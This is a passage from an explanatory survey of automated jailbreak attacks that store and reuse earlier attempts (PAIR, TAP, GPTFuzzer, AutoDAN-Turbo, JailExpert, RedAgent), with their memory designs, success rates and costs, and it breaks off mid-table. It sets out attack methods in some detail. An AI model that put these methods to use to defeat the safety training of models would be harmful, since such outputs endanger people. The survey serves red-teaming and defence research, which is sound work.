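# Jailbreak attacks that learn from earlier attempts, and defences against them

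## Aligned models, jailbreaks and attacks by trial and error

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets a language model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand and shared them on social media soon after ChatGPT came out. Since 2023 researchers have automated much of the search by having one language model write a prompt, a second answer it, and the answer inform the next prompt. Many of these attacks start from scratch with each new request. Some newer attacks store earlier attempts, for example in a searchable library or a graph, and use them to write the next prompt. These attacks should improve with practice, but whether they do, and how to defend against them, remain open questions in a small but fast-growing literature.

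### What safety training does

A language model is first trained to predict text, using an enormous and varied collection of writing. This stage, called pretraining, can leave it able to explain how to make a bomb as well as how to make a pizza, to use the examples in *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin, 2025). Developers then train it further so that it refuses to explain the bomb but still explains the pizza. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's responses and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Other methods use an AI system for some of the comparisons. The result is called an aligned model, which in this literature means only that the model has been trained to refuse harmful requests and help with others. A refusal is usually a sentence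 or two in which the model apologizes and says it cannot help.

Aligned models refuse plain harmful requests fairly reliably. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave five commercial models 388 undisguised harmful instructions. GPT-4 complied with 8% of them and GPT-3.5 with about 2%, while two Claude models and PaLM 2 complied with none.

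A model that refuses a request may answer it when it is reworded. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, gave a mild example in which a user asks what tools are needed to cut down a stop sign. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 both refused the question but answered an altered form of it. The attacks that Wei and colleagues built succeeded on over 96% of the harmful requests they tested, including all 32 in a set drawn from the developers' own safety testing, which past training was supposed to have dealt with.

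Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for why jailbreaks work. The first is *competing objectives*. Training rewards a model for continuing text plausibly and following instructions as well as for being safe, and an attacker can write a prompt so that refusing would go against the first two aims. The second is *mismatched generalization*. Pretraining covers a much wider range of text than safety training does, so a model can understand some forms of request that it has never learned to refuse.

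There is decent evidence for both explanations. Jailbreaks designed from these two principles did better than the ones already in circulation, and when Wei and colleagues changed the ingredient that was supposed to make them effective, the effect disappeared. Still, a principle can help someone build jailbreaks without correctly describing what happens inside the model. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two explanations the prominent hypothesis and describes the reasons for failure as "insufficiently understood". A more recent test is consistent with the hypothesis but doesn't settle much. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) found that one open-weight model resisted familiar techniques fairly well one at a time but gave way far more often when they were combined. The evidence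 is coarse, because they used only 70 prompts in seven categories of harm and the success rates they report are all multiples of one seventh.

If the hypothesis is right, bigger models alone will not solve the problem. Wei and colleagues argue that scale does not resolve the conflict between objectives, and that a more capable model may have more abilities that safety training did not cover.

### Why developers attack their own models

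Developers try to find these gaps before anyone else does by attacking their own systems, a practice called red teaming. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a key part of how companies find and fix weaknesses before release. Experts from various fields wrote prompts by hand to expose failures in early versions of GPT-4. Writing prompts by hand is slow, and no team of people can cover every input a general-purpose model might receive.

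An automated attack can try more prompts, and developers can also use the prompts it produces to train models. Mazeika and colleagues ran an automated attack against a model during its safety training and taught the model to refuse the prompts the attack produced. This defence worked better against the attack of Zou and colleagues than any earlier one.

Tools for finding jailbreaks can also be used to carry them out, a risk that researchers in the field mostly acknowledge. Wei and colleagues withheld their strongest prompts and informed OpenAI and Anthropic before publishing, and Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with four companies.

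### What the attacker can see and do

A threat model states what an attacker knows and can do. The usual one here is the *black box*, in which the attacker sends text and reads the replies. The model's internal weights, the probabilities it assigns to words and the workings of any safety filter stay hidden. Wei and colleagues also rule out changing the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) or editing the conversation record. An ordinary customer has roughly this level of access. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) point out in *Tree of Attacks* that if such attacks succeed, keeping a model's details secret, as most companies do, does not protect it.

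The attacker also has a budget, a fixed number of attempts for each harmful request. An attempt is one prompt sent to the target, with its response and score. Budgets in this literature run to dozens of attempts. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) allowed at most 90, and *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allowed 80. By comparison, the attack of Zou and colleagues, which needs access to the model's weights, uses about 256,000 queries per request, according to Chao and colleagues.

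### The basic loop

Within that budget, the *attacker model* writes a prompt and the *target model*, the aligned model under attack, answers it. The *judge*, which may be another language model or a smaller classifier, scores how far the answer fulfils the harmful request. If the score counts as a success, the attack stops. Otherwise, the prompt, answer and score go back to the attacker model, which writes a new prompt.

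Suppose a developer has trained a model never to give out pizza recipes. The attacker model asks for one and gets a refusal, which the judge scores 1 out of 10. It rewords the prompt and gets a short history of pizza with no recipe, which the judge scores 3. Because the second wording did better, the attacker model writes a third prompt closer to it, and continues this way until it gets a recipe or the allowed attempts run out.

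In the attack of Chao and colleagues, the attacker model receives the whole history of its current line of attempts. The target model receives each prompt without that history, so nothing on the target's side connects the third attempt with the two before it.

### Test requests and the attack success rate

To measure an attack, researchers need a list of requests that aligned models should refuse, called *test requests*. Two such lists are very common.

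Zou and colleagues made AdvBench for their 2023 paper. It has 500 harmful strings, which an attack must make the model reproduce exactly, and 500 harmful behaviours, which are instructions a malicious user might give. Later work mostly uses the behaviours (the version that Zhang and colleagues used has 520). An attack succeeds on a behaviour if the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply.

HarmBench followed in 2024 with 510 behaviours, 400 of them text-only. Mazeika and colleagues used the acceptable-use policies of four AI companies to write requests that would break laws or widely held norms. Some come with a long context, so that a model could help in ways a search engine mostly couldn't. They also reserved 410 behaviours for testing and forbid tuning attacks or defences on them. In their first comparison, of 18 attacks and 33 models and defences, no attack or defence worked in every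 case, and larger models were no more robust than smaller ones. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) rates HarmBench especially valuable for repeated rounds of safety training, because it lets researchers develop attacks and defences together under controlled conditions.

The standard measure is the *attack success rate* (ASR). Mazeika and colleagues define it as the share of an attack's prompts that produce the behaviour. For attacks that try repeatedly the unit is the request: ASR is the share of test requests for which the judge counts at least one attempt as successful within the budget. With M test requests and a budget of B attempts for each,

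ASR = (1/M) · Σⱼ maxᵢ c(xᵢⱼ, yⱼ), for j = 1 to M and i = 1 to B,

where yⱼ is the j-th request, xᵢⱼ is the target's response to the i-th attempt at it, and c is 1 if the judge counts that response as a success and 0 if not. If 42 requests out of 50 yield at least one success, the ASR is 84%, whether the successes came on the first attempt or the last.

Because that formula takes the maximum over attempts, the expected ASR rises with the number of attempts even if the attack learns nothing. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the expected ASR is about 40% with 10 attempts per request and about 98% with 80. A high ASR therefore doesn't show that an attack learns unless we know how many attempts it made and what blind repetition would have achieved with the same number.

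It is also unsafe to compare the ASR in one paper with the ASR in another. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the maximum length of the target's response could shift the ASR by up to 30%. Papers also use different judges, which make mistakes and set different thresholds for success. In *AJAR*, Dou and Yang (2026) score responses from 1 to 5 and count a 4 or a 5 as success. They warn readers against ranking their three attacks by ASR, because the attacks did not all use the same scoring instructions. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published conclusions about which attack is stronger or which system is safer rest on comparisons of unlike things.

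### PAIR and TAP

Two attacks from 2023 gave the field its basic designs, and researchers still use both as baselines. PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), by Chao and colleagues, is nearly the simplest form of the trial-and-error loop. An attacker model repeatedly revises a prompt based on its previous failures, writing a short assessment of what to improve before each revision. In practice, PAIR runs many short sequences of revisions in parallel, each with its own history.

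PAIR jailbroke Vicuna, a small open model, on 88% of 100 test requests, Gemini Pro on 73% and GPT-4 on 48%. It succeeded on only 4% of requests with Llama 2 and none with Claude 2. Chao and colleagues attribute these low rates to the two models' extensive safety training. All five models are now several generations old.

Most of PAIR's successes came on the first or second prompt in a line of attempts. Longer lines brought diminishing returns, and very long ones did worse because the attacker model got stuck repeating itself. A good part of PAIR's success therefore seems to come from trying many different openings, and less of it from refining prompts after they fail.

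TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), by Mehrotra and colleagues, adds branching and two kinds of pruning to PAIR. It writes several new versions of a prompt where PAIR writes one, so the attempts form a tree. Before anything goes to the target, the judge discards prompts that have drifted off the subject. If the original request was about cutting down a stop sign, for example, a prompt about repairing a fallen one is discarded. After the target has answered, TAP keeps only the highest-scoring attempts and grows the next branches from those.

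Mehrotra and colleagues tested the parts separately against GPT-4 Turbo, on 50 requests from AdvBench:

| Version | ASR | Average queries per request |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| Without off-topic pruning | 72% | 55.4 |
| Without branching | 48% | 33.1 |

Branching accounts for most of TAP's success and pruning for most of its efficiency, at least on this one target and this short list of requests. TAP also still works against the much newer Kimi K2.5. Zhang and colleagues ran it on that model in 2026 as a baseline for their own attack and got an average ASR of 55% over three groups of 50 requests, though the rate varied widely between groups.

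### Starting from nothing, and what it takes not to

PAIR starts each new test request with an empty history, and TAP starts a new tree whose root also has an empty history, so neither attack keeps what it found on earlier requests. If much the same approach would work on fifty requests, PAIR or TAP has to discover it fifty times. Zhang and colleagues call this sort of experience "local and short-lived".

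PAIR's designers wrote a handful of worked examples into the attacker model's instructions. When Chao and colleagues removed them, the ASR against Vicuna fell from 93% to 76%. The examples evidently help, but they don't change from one request to the next.

To do better, an attack needs a store that persists after the request ends, perhaps a library of general strategies, and a way to find the right entry in it. Three ordinary computing tools handle most of the storage and retrieval.

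An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text, produced so that texts of similar meaning get similar lists. Real embeddings often contain hundreds of numbers. In a simplified example with two, "how to bake bread" might become (0.9, 0.1), "recipe for a loaf" (0.8, 0.2) and "changing a tyre" (0.1, 0.9). A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosine is 0.99 for the two baking phrases, although they have no important word in common, and 0.22 for "how to bake bread" and "changing a tyre".

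*Retrieval* means finding the stored entries most relevant to the current situation, usually by comparing embeddings. For example, when a cook types "my loaf came out flat", the program turns the sentence into an embedding and returns the three closest notes from a file of thousands.

A *knowledge graph* stores items (nodes) and the relations between them (edges). For example, "basil" and "tomato" might be nodes joined by an edge labelled "goes with", whose weight rises each time a recipe combining them turns out well. Edges labelled "contains" join a third node, "Margherita pizza", to both. A cook with too many tomatoes can follow the edges from "tomato" to "basil" and then to "Margherita pizza". A search for notes resembling the word "tomato" could easily miss this route.

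## What it means for an attack to carry knowledge forward

The cook's notes and the graph of ingredients are useful because someone recorded how earlier dishes turned out and checks the record before cooking again. Similarly, an attack that learns from earlier attempts records how earlier prompts turned out and uses that record when choosing the next one.

### A definition

Let attempt t consist of a prompt pₜ, the target's response yₜ and the judge's score sₜ. Let g be the test request, and let Kₜ be the contents of the store after attempt t. The attack repeats two steps:

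pₜ = compose(g, Kₜ₋₁)

Kₜ = update(Kₜ₋₁, pₜ, yₜ, sₜ)

An *attack memory* is any store outside the conversation with the target that the attacker model reads before it writes the next prompt and that the attack updates after the target responds.

An attack must both record what it learns and use that record in later attempts. PAIR's fixed worked examples are not a memory, because the attack never updates them with what it finds. A log that is never read doesn't qualify either, because it has no effect on later attempts. The two steps can happen at different times. An attack can fill its store before testing and only read from it during testing, as Liu, Li and colleagues do in *AutoDAN-Turbo* (2024). The store still counts because earlier attempts filled it.

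The definition doesn't specify what the store holds. PAIR keeps whole attempts. The attack in *RedCodeAgent* (2025), which targets AI systems that write and run code, keeps only successes. JailExpert, the attack in *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2025), keeps more than either. Each entry contains an original request, the finished prompt, the method that turned one into the other, and a count of how often that method has succeeded and failed. Because failures count too, an entry that once looked good can later look worse.

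The general idea is much older than jailbreaking. Wang and colleagues took it from case-based reasoning, a classic AI technique in which a program solves a new problem by finding a similar old one and adapting its solution.

### Four scopes of reuse

Attacks differ in how widely they reuse what they learn. An attack may apply it to later attempts on the same request, other branches of the same search, other requests, or other target models.

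PAIR's history is the clearest example of reuse between attempts on one request. It counts as a memory under the definition above, but a very small one. In the main experiments of Chao and colleagues, each line of attempts was at most three prompts long, so the attacker model never had more than two earlier attempts to read.

An attack can carry knowledge forward within a branch without sharing it between branches. PAIR's parallel lines of attack don't share information, so thirty of them can all make the same mistake. In TAP, a new prompt inherits the history of its own branch but not of the others. Later attacks, including *Graph of Attacks* (Akbar-Tajari, Pilehvar and Mahmoody, 2025), share progress between simultaneous lines of attack.

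With reuse between requests, an attack keeps what it stored during one request and uses it on later ones. *RedCodeAgent* describes a simple version, in which the attack starts with an empty memory, works through the test requests in order, and saves what worked after each success. Schwartz, Bespalov and colleagues (2025), in *Graph of Attacks with Pruning*, combine this with reuse between branches. Their attack, GAP, keeps its successful lines of attack in one buffer and gives the attacker model the best of them, whichever branch or request they came from.

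Experimenters choose when to clear an attack's memory, and that choice affects what a result means. On one of its two benchmarks, *RedCodeAgent* reports its main results with the memory emptied at the start of each risk category. The attack could therefore reuse lessons only from earlier requests in the same category.

Reuse between requests also makes the attack success rate (ASR) harder to interpret. PAIR treats the first request and the hundredth identically, so the order of requests doesn't matter. An attack with a lasting memory has an empty store at the first request and a full one by the hundredth, and an ASR averaged over the list combines results from both conditions. A longer list could therefore raise the average even if the attack were unchanged.

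The widest scope is reuse between target models. Wang and colleagues tested it by giving JailExpert only experience from other models, then running it on 110 requests:

| Target | Experience from Llama 2 7B | Experience from GPT-4 Turbo | Experience from the target itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 94% | 99% | 91% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 89% | 89% | 96% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 99% | 100% | 100% |

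Experience from attacking other models worked about as well as experience from attacking the target itself, and slightly better on Llama 2 13B. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models share weaknesses because their architectures or safety training are similar. That seems plausible for these models, which all date from 2023 and 2024, but it gives little reason to expect the experience to transfer to a new model with different safety training.

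Finished prompts transfer less reliably. When Chao and colleagues took prompts that had jailbroken GPT-4 and tried them on other models, 71% worked on Vicuna, 65% on GPT-3.5 and 44% on Gemini Pro, but only 2% worked on Llama 2 and none on Claude 2. These results aren't directly comparable with JailExpert's, because JailExpert adapts its prompts to the request and makes several attempts. Still, a prompt that works on one model may be useless against another, and an attack that stores only prompts has the same limitation. It is unclear whether memories transfer between the recent models that Zhang and colleagues attacked, because they built a separate memory for each model and did not test it against the others.

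### Attacks that build on the past in other ways

Some attacks depend heavily on what came before but have no attack memory. The most common kind is a long conversation that escalates. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024) presents one such attack, Crescendo, which opens with an innocuous question related to the real aim and moves towards that aim in small steps, using the target's replies to steer each next step. Only the conversation accumulates, and the target has to read it for the attack to work.

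One way to separate escalation from attack memory is to wipe the target's conversation history before every prompt. PAIR would work as before, since its target never sees the earlier attempts. Crescendo would lose the earlier turns it builds on. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025), an overview of red teaming, similarly calls models that keep no conversation history inherently more resistant to Crescendo. An attacker could combine the methods by keeping notes on which conversations went well, but only the notes would count as attack memory.

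Another kind of attack carries knowledge in the attacker model's weights. JailPO, for example, trains the attacker model on preferences between prompts so that it becomes more likely to write the preferred kind. Zhang and colleagues group it with attacks that search afresh for each request, which seems a little unfair, because training clearly carries something forward. But nobody can read a list of what worked from the weights, delete one lesson that has stopped working, or transfer the lessons to a different attacker model without more training. All three are easy with a written store, where a new entry can also affect the very next prompt.

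Some research on attacks also uses "memory" for a store that belongs to the victim. Park, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Attack*, feed instructions step by step into the target's conversation memory until the target gives them priority over its safety training. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, cover a more lasting version, in which an attacker plants text that an AI agent saves and acts on in later sessions. An attacker can also hide text in documents the target will consult. All these attacks corrupt something the defender owns and can, at least in principle, inspect and clean. A defender usually can't see the attacker's own memory and has to infer from the prompts that it exists.

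### Seed pools and notebooks

Some attacks are harder to classify, such as GPTFuzzer, which Yu, Lin and colleagues present in *GPTFUZZER* (2023). It adapts fuzzing, a software-testing technique in which a program feeds altered inputs to another program to try to break it. GPTFuzzer starts with a pool of jailbreak templates that people wrote and posted online. It picks one, alters it, inserts a harmful question and sends the result to the target. It adds the altered template to the pool if the attempt succeeds and discards it otherwise.

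The pool of templates is an attack memory, which the attack reads before each prompt and updates according to the result. Failures also affect later choices under one of the selection rules, which ranks templates by their average success so far plus a bonus for those rarely tried. A template that keeps failing gradually falls down this ranking.

The initial templates, by contrast, come from other people's attempts, so they belong to K₀, the contents of the store before the attack begins. An attack can do well because K₀ was good or because it learned something afterwards, so success alone isn't evidence of learning. Yu and colleagues report success rates above 90% against ChatGPT and Llama 2 even when they started with templates that had failed. The initial templates alone can't explain those rates, though trying many altered copies of them might produce similar results without much help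 from the pool.

How far GPTFuzzer carries knowledge forward depends on how it is used. Zhang and colleagues list it among attacks that reuse experience from earlier requests, while Schwartz and colleagues say that it starts each run independently. These descriptions are compatible because its pool of templates lasts for one run, which may cover one request or many. An experimenter can also keep the pool for later runs, as Wang and colleagues did. They replaced GPTFuzzer's 77 original templates with 48 from its own successful attacks on a different set of requests, and it then succeeded more often and with fewer queries against Llama 2 7B.

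A red teamer also has an attack memory if they write down each prompt, the model's reply and how close the attempt came to succeeding, then reread these notes before trying again. This meets every part of the definition, with the person as both attacker and judge. Anything the person remembers but doesn't write down is more like the weights of an attacker model, because nobody else can read or correct it.

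Automated attacks can keep notes much like the red teamer's. *RedEvoAgent* (2026) describes an attacker model that chooses among several existing jailbreak tools. Its store is a short document summarizing how well each tool has worked and how to combine them, and the attack inserts this document into the model's instructions. People can also add to an attack's notes. Liu and colleagues, for example, can add strategies from published papers to their library. It is therefore important to check what the store contained at the start when an attack has supposedly learned by itself.

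### When memory saves attempts

Having a memory doesn't guarantee that an attack will do better. Suppose there are ten approaches and exactly one works for each request. An attack without a memory tries them in random order and never repeats one. The approach that works is equally likely to be in any of the ten positions, so the attack needs (1 + 2 + … + 10)/10 = 5.5 tries on average.

Now give the attack a memory with room for one entry, the approach that worked last time, and have it try that approach first. Let q be the probability that the same approach works again. If it does, the attack needs one try. If not, it has wasted a try and must search the other nine in random order, which takes five more on average and makes six in total. The mean is therefore

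q × 1 + (1 − q) × 6 = 6 − 5q.

The table shows this average for three values of q, along with the share of requests that the attack solves if it has a budget of only five tries:

| Method | Average tries | Solved within five tries |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 5.5 | 50% |
| Last success first, q = 0.6 | 3.0 | 78% |
| Last success first, q = 0.1 | 5.5 | 50% |
| Last success first, q = 0 | 6.0 | 44% |

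At q = 0.6, memory nearly halves the average number of tries. At q = 0.1 it makes no difference, because a random guess would also be right one time in ten. With n possible approaches, memory breaks even at q = 1/n and adds tries below that. When there are many approaches, even a weak tendency for the same one to work again therefore makes memory worthwhile.

A large attempt budget can completely hide the benefit of memory. With ten tries, every version in the table solves every request, so the ASR is 100% however good the memory is. The number of attempts per success would then be the better measure.

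In the example, a bad entry adds at most half a try on average, while a perfect one saves four and a half. A larger store can add more. If the attack first works through four remembered approaches that no longer succeed, the average rises to 7.5 tries, and the attack succeeds within five tries on only 17% of requests. A record that an approach has stopped working lets the attack skip it. At q = 0, skipping the last success and searching the other nine approaches takes 5.0 tries on average, which is fewer than with no memory. This is a good reason to record failures, as JailExpert does, or to retire stale entries, as Zhang and colleagues do.

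In real attacks, several approaches may work for one request, and the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time. But q still represents how often the target fails in the same way twice. It can be low because requests differ, because the attack has moved to another model, or because the developer has fixed the weakness.

In an example of repair from Yu and colleagues, a template that worked on an older version of ChatGPT failed on an updated version after the developer improved how it refuses. When they modified the template, it worked on both versions. In terms of the example, the update brought q close to zero for that exact wording but apparently not for similar wordings. One template is thin evidence, but it suggests that a store of general approaches may outlast a store of finished prompts, and that a repair has to cover the variants to make either store stale.

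Memory therefore helps an attack only while the target keeps failing in the same ways. If a developer fixes each weakness soon after attackers find it, the attackers' memory fills up with approaches that no longer work, and an attack that keeps relying on them will need more attempts than one that starts without any memory.

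## Libraries of past strategies

AutoDAN-Turbo keeps a *strategy library*, an attack memory whose entries describe approaches that could apply to many requests. Liu and colleagues released AutoDAN-Turbo in October 2024 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025.

### How AutoDAN-Turbo fills its library

AutoDAN-Turbo uses an attacker model, a target model and a judge, and adds a *summarizer*, a language model that compares two attempts and explains why one did better. Liu and colleagues define a strategy as any text that raises the judge's score when the attacker adds it to a prompt.

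The library starts empty. In the first stage, the attacker model works on a small set of requests without guidance, and the system logs every prompt, response and score. It then draws random pairs of attempts from the log. When one attempt scored higher, the summarizer compares the two prompts, gives the difference a name and a short definition, and attaches the higher-scoring prompt as an example. The system also gives the summarizer the names and definitions already in the library, to avoid recording the same idea twice.

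In the second stage, the attack searches the library after each response and puts relevant entries into the attacker model's instructions for the next prompt. If the score then rises, the summarizer adds a new entry describing what changed.

In the pizza example, the first prompt drew a flat refusal that scored 1, and the second drew a short history of pizza that scored 3. The summarizer describes how the second prompt differed from the first. The system stores this description, with the score increase of 2, under an embedding of the refusal.

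Unlike JailExpert's memory, AutoDAN-Turbo's library records only improvements, so an approach that never raised a score leaves no entry. However, if the entries AutoDAN-Turbo retrieves barely raised the score, it treats them as warnings and instructs the attacker model to avoid them and try something else. If they helped moderately, it lets the attacker model combine several, and if they helped a lot, it instructs the model to follow the best one.

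In this design, the summarizer may be wrong about why a score rose, because two prompts can differ in a dozen ways and judges make mistakes. Each entry is therefore a guess about what raised the score, and the attack tests that guess only when it reuses the entry.

### Why it files strategies under responses

AutoDAN-Turbo stores each jailbreak strategy under a *key*, the information later used to find it. The key is the target's response to the weaker of the two prompts, rather than the harmful request. Liu and colleagues reason that the strategy improved on that response, so it may help again when a target responds in a similar way. The attacker can search by response because it has one from the target when it needs a strategy.

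The search has two steps. The attack first shortlists the entries whose keys are most similar to the latest response, taking twice as many as it needs, and then keeps the half with the largest past gains. Suppose it needs one entry and the library holds three:

| Entry | Similarity of key to latest response | Past gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 1 |
| B | 0.93 | 4 |
| C | 0.60 | 6 |

The attack shortlists A and B and keeps B. It excludes C, despite C's larger gain, because C helped after a quite different kind of response.

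This key has some drawbacks. There is no response to search with before the first attempt, so the attacker model writes its first prompt without the library. If a target refuses everything in the same few words, most keys will be about equally similar, and the search can do little more than pick the largest past gains. Embeddings also capture subject matter, so a partial answer about pizza may be closer to other texts about pizza than to other partial answers. Liu and colleagues report no comparison with other keys, so their reasoning is plausible but untested.

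### Results on HarmBench

Liu and colleagues started the library with 50 requests used by Chao and colleagues. They then ran the attack on HarmBench's 400 text-only requests for five rounds, adding to the library as they went. To get the results, they froze the library and ran the attack on the same 400 requests once more. The attack could make up to 150 attempts at each request in a round.

Gemma 7B, a small open model, judged responses during the attack, but HarmBench's classifier determined which attacks had succeeded. This is a good precaution, since an attack can learn to exploit its own judge's mistakes, and a different classifier won't necessarily make the same ones.

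The table shows the results for AutoDAN-Turbo with two attacker models, and for the three strongest baselines:

| Attack | Average ASR over eight targets | ASR on GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo, Llama 3 70B as attacker | 57.7% | 88.5% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, Gemma 7B as attacker | 56.4% | 83.8% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 33.1% | 51.7% |
| TAP | 26.0% | 35.8% |
| PAIR | 22.8% | 31.6% |

The best baseline, Rainbow Teaming, uses eight approaches that people chose in advance. Its success rate was 33.1%, and AutoDAN-Turbo beat it by 24.6 percentage points. In their abstract, Liu and colleagues report the relative increase, 74.3%, which is easy to mistake for a difference in percentage points.

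AutoDAN-Turbo also scored highest on StrongREJECT, which rates how fully and usefully a response answers the harmful request on a scale from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.25, against 0.13 for Rainbow Teaming. An average that low alongside an ASR of 57.7% suggests that many of the responses HarmBench counted as successes were fairly weak answers.

The attack almost completely failed against Claude 2.1. With Gemma 7B as the attacker, it succeeded on 1.6% of requests, compared with 2.8% for PAIR and 2.0% for sending the harmful requests unaltered. With 400 requests, these differences amount to a few successes, so the library gave no visible benefit. This may be because the library grows only when a score rises, and scores rarely rise against a model that refuses nearly everything.

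Developers have since replaced all the models in these tests, but a 2026 rerun of AutoDAN-Turbo gives a more recent comparison.

### Practising on the test requests

The HarmBench result might reflect memory of particular successful prompts more than knowledge of general strategies. By the final round, AutoDAN-Turbo had already worked through the same 400 requests five times. Its library entries also contain example prompts, so the attacker model could be shown a prompt that had already worked on the same request.

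Liu and colleagues answer part of this objection by giving the baselines the same total number of iterations. This is fair for measuring how many of 400 known requests an attack can solve with a given amount of effort. But extra attempts help PAIR and TAP only if they differ from earlier ones. Liu and colleagues set their models to generate text deterministically, so the same input should always produce the same output, and an attack that starts each run from scratch could repeat itself.

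The reported results for larger budgets are consistent with this. PAIR and TAP stop improving by 25 attempts per request, and each method's success rates at 125 attempts match its rates at 25 to the decimal place. AutoDAN-Turbo keeps improving over the same range, for example from 46.0% to 63.8% against Llama 3 70B. This could mean that the library keeps giving the attacker model new things to try, or that the experiment left the baselines no way to use their extra attempts.

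Another result makes the plateau hard to interpret. When Liu and colleagues counted queries separately, PAIR's successful attacks on Llama 2 7B took an average of 88.6 queries. Many of those successes must have come well after the 25th query, so PAIR's success rate should have kept rising. Perhaps the two tests counted queries differently. Either way, it is unclear how strong the baselines were, and therefore how large AutoDAN-Turbo's lead should be.

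A test on new requests is better evidence against the objection. Liu and colleagues took libraries built using HarmBench and tried them on requests from four other sources, including AdvBench. The success rate fell by less than 4%. It should have fallen much further if the libraries had mostly stored answers to particular requests.

The new requests might have been easier than HarmBench's, which would hide some of the loss. The test also compares AutoDAN-Turbo only with itself. The results are good evidence that the attack remains effective on new requests, but its 24.6-point lead over Rainbow Teaming was measured entirely on requests it had practised on.

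### Using the library on other models

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a library works with other models. They built one using Llama 2 7B as both attacker and target, which produced 21 strategies. They then froze it and tried it with seven attacker models against seven targets. The table shows the results for two of those attackers, with the success rates from the main experiment, where Gemma 7B used a library that it had built itself:

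| Target | Llama 2 7B attacking with the 21 strategies | Gemma 7B attacking with the 21 strategies | Gemma 7B attacking with its own library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 27.5% | 33.0% | 36.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 31.8% | 34.4% | 34.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 33.4% | 42.6% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39.2% | 50.6% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 41.3% | 56.8% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 41.4% | 62.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 48.0% | 62.2% | 66.3% |
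| Mean | 37.5% | 48.9% | 52.5% |

Gemma's mean was only 3.6 points lower with the borrowed library of 21 strategies than with its own, which had 73 strategies where Liu and colleagues report its size. Replacing Llama 2 7B with Gemma as the attacker, while keeping the same 21 strategies, made a difference of 11.4 points. The skill of the attacker model therefore seems to matter more than which library it uses. The table has no run in which Gemma worked without a library, so it can't show how much either library contributed.

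Liu and colleagues then let the attacker models keep learning. Gemma added between 5 and 10 strategies per target, and its mean success rate rose from 48.9% to 51.1%. Llama 2 7B found no new strategies against any of the seven targets. A weak attacker model may stop finding new strategies, however long it continues.

People can also add strategies to the library. Liu and colleagues added seven human-designed strategies from published papers. With Llama 3 70B as the attacker, the success rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 88.5% to 90.2% when the strategies were included from the start, and to 93.4% when they were added after the attack had stopped finding new strategies by itself. They suggest that adding them later worked better because the attack could combine them with an already full library.

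The corresponding figures for the Gemma attacker are inconsistent, because of either an error or an unexplained second run. The main results give it a success rate of 83.8% against GPT-4 Turbo, but the experiment with human strategies starts from 73.8%. The reported average of 56.4% over eight targets fits only the higher figure. Adding human strategies gave rates of 74.4% and 81.9%, and the reported gains of 0.6 and 8.1 points fit only the lower starting figure. If 83.8% is right, the human strategies made the attack worse. The 88.5% result is unaffected, since it comes from the other attacker model.

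### The cost of building a library

With a finished library, AutoDAN-Turbo needed an average of 6.7 queries per successful jailbreak, compared with 52.6 for PAIR and 51.7 for TAP. These averages exclude the queries used to build the library. Liu and colleagues report that the success rates in their main results required a learning stage of about 50,000 queries, or 125 for each HarmBench request.

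A rough calculation shows when this investment pays off. Each success with the library saves about 46 queries compared with PAIR, so the attacker recovers the cost after

50,000 / (52.6 − 6.7) ≈ 1,090 successes.

This estimate is approximate, because the averages exclude failed attacks and the two methods succeed on different requests. Still, an attacker interested in only a few dozen requests would do better with PAIR, if PAIR could succeed on them. A company that tests its models every week could make up for the initial work of building a library fairly quickly. Anyone who obtains an existing library could also benefit quickly, since the transfer results suggest that it would still work reasonably well.

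### What other systems store

The RedAgent attack (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) organizes its long-term memory by type of harmful request. Each entry records a successful attempt, including the strategy used and the parts of the prompt that seemed to matter. A separate short-term memory holds scores and comments from the last few attempts. A planning model uses both memories to choose the next attempt. Xu and colleagues initially stocked the long-term memory with strategies from earlier research and from jailbreaks that people had shared online.

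Xu and colleagues report an average success rate above 90% on 50 requests, usually with fewer than five queries per success. They give the query budget as 60 in one place and 40 in another, but the discrepancy matters little if most successes took fewer than five queries.

For each model RedAgent was tested on, the five most common strategies accounted for more than half of all successes, and a single strategy accounted for 58.7% of those against GPT-4 Turbo. This suggests that targets keep failing in the same few ways, which a memory of past attacks could exploit. But the counts reflect how often RedAgent chose a strategy as well as how well it worked. A memory that recommends previously successful strategies will lead the attacker to choose them more often, which gives them more chances to succeed and raises their counts further.

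*RedEvoAgent* addresses this feedback loop. It attacks AI agents, which can run software and change files as well as write text. The system measures how well each jailbreak tool works alone before writing its document of advice on the tools. When an attack that used several tools succeeds, the system credits only the last one used.

Both measures helped in one setting where *RedEvoAgent* reports tests of the separate parts:

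| What the attacker model had | ASR |
|---|---|
| No document | 77.5% |
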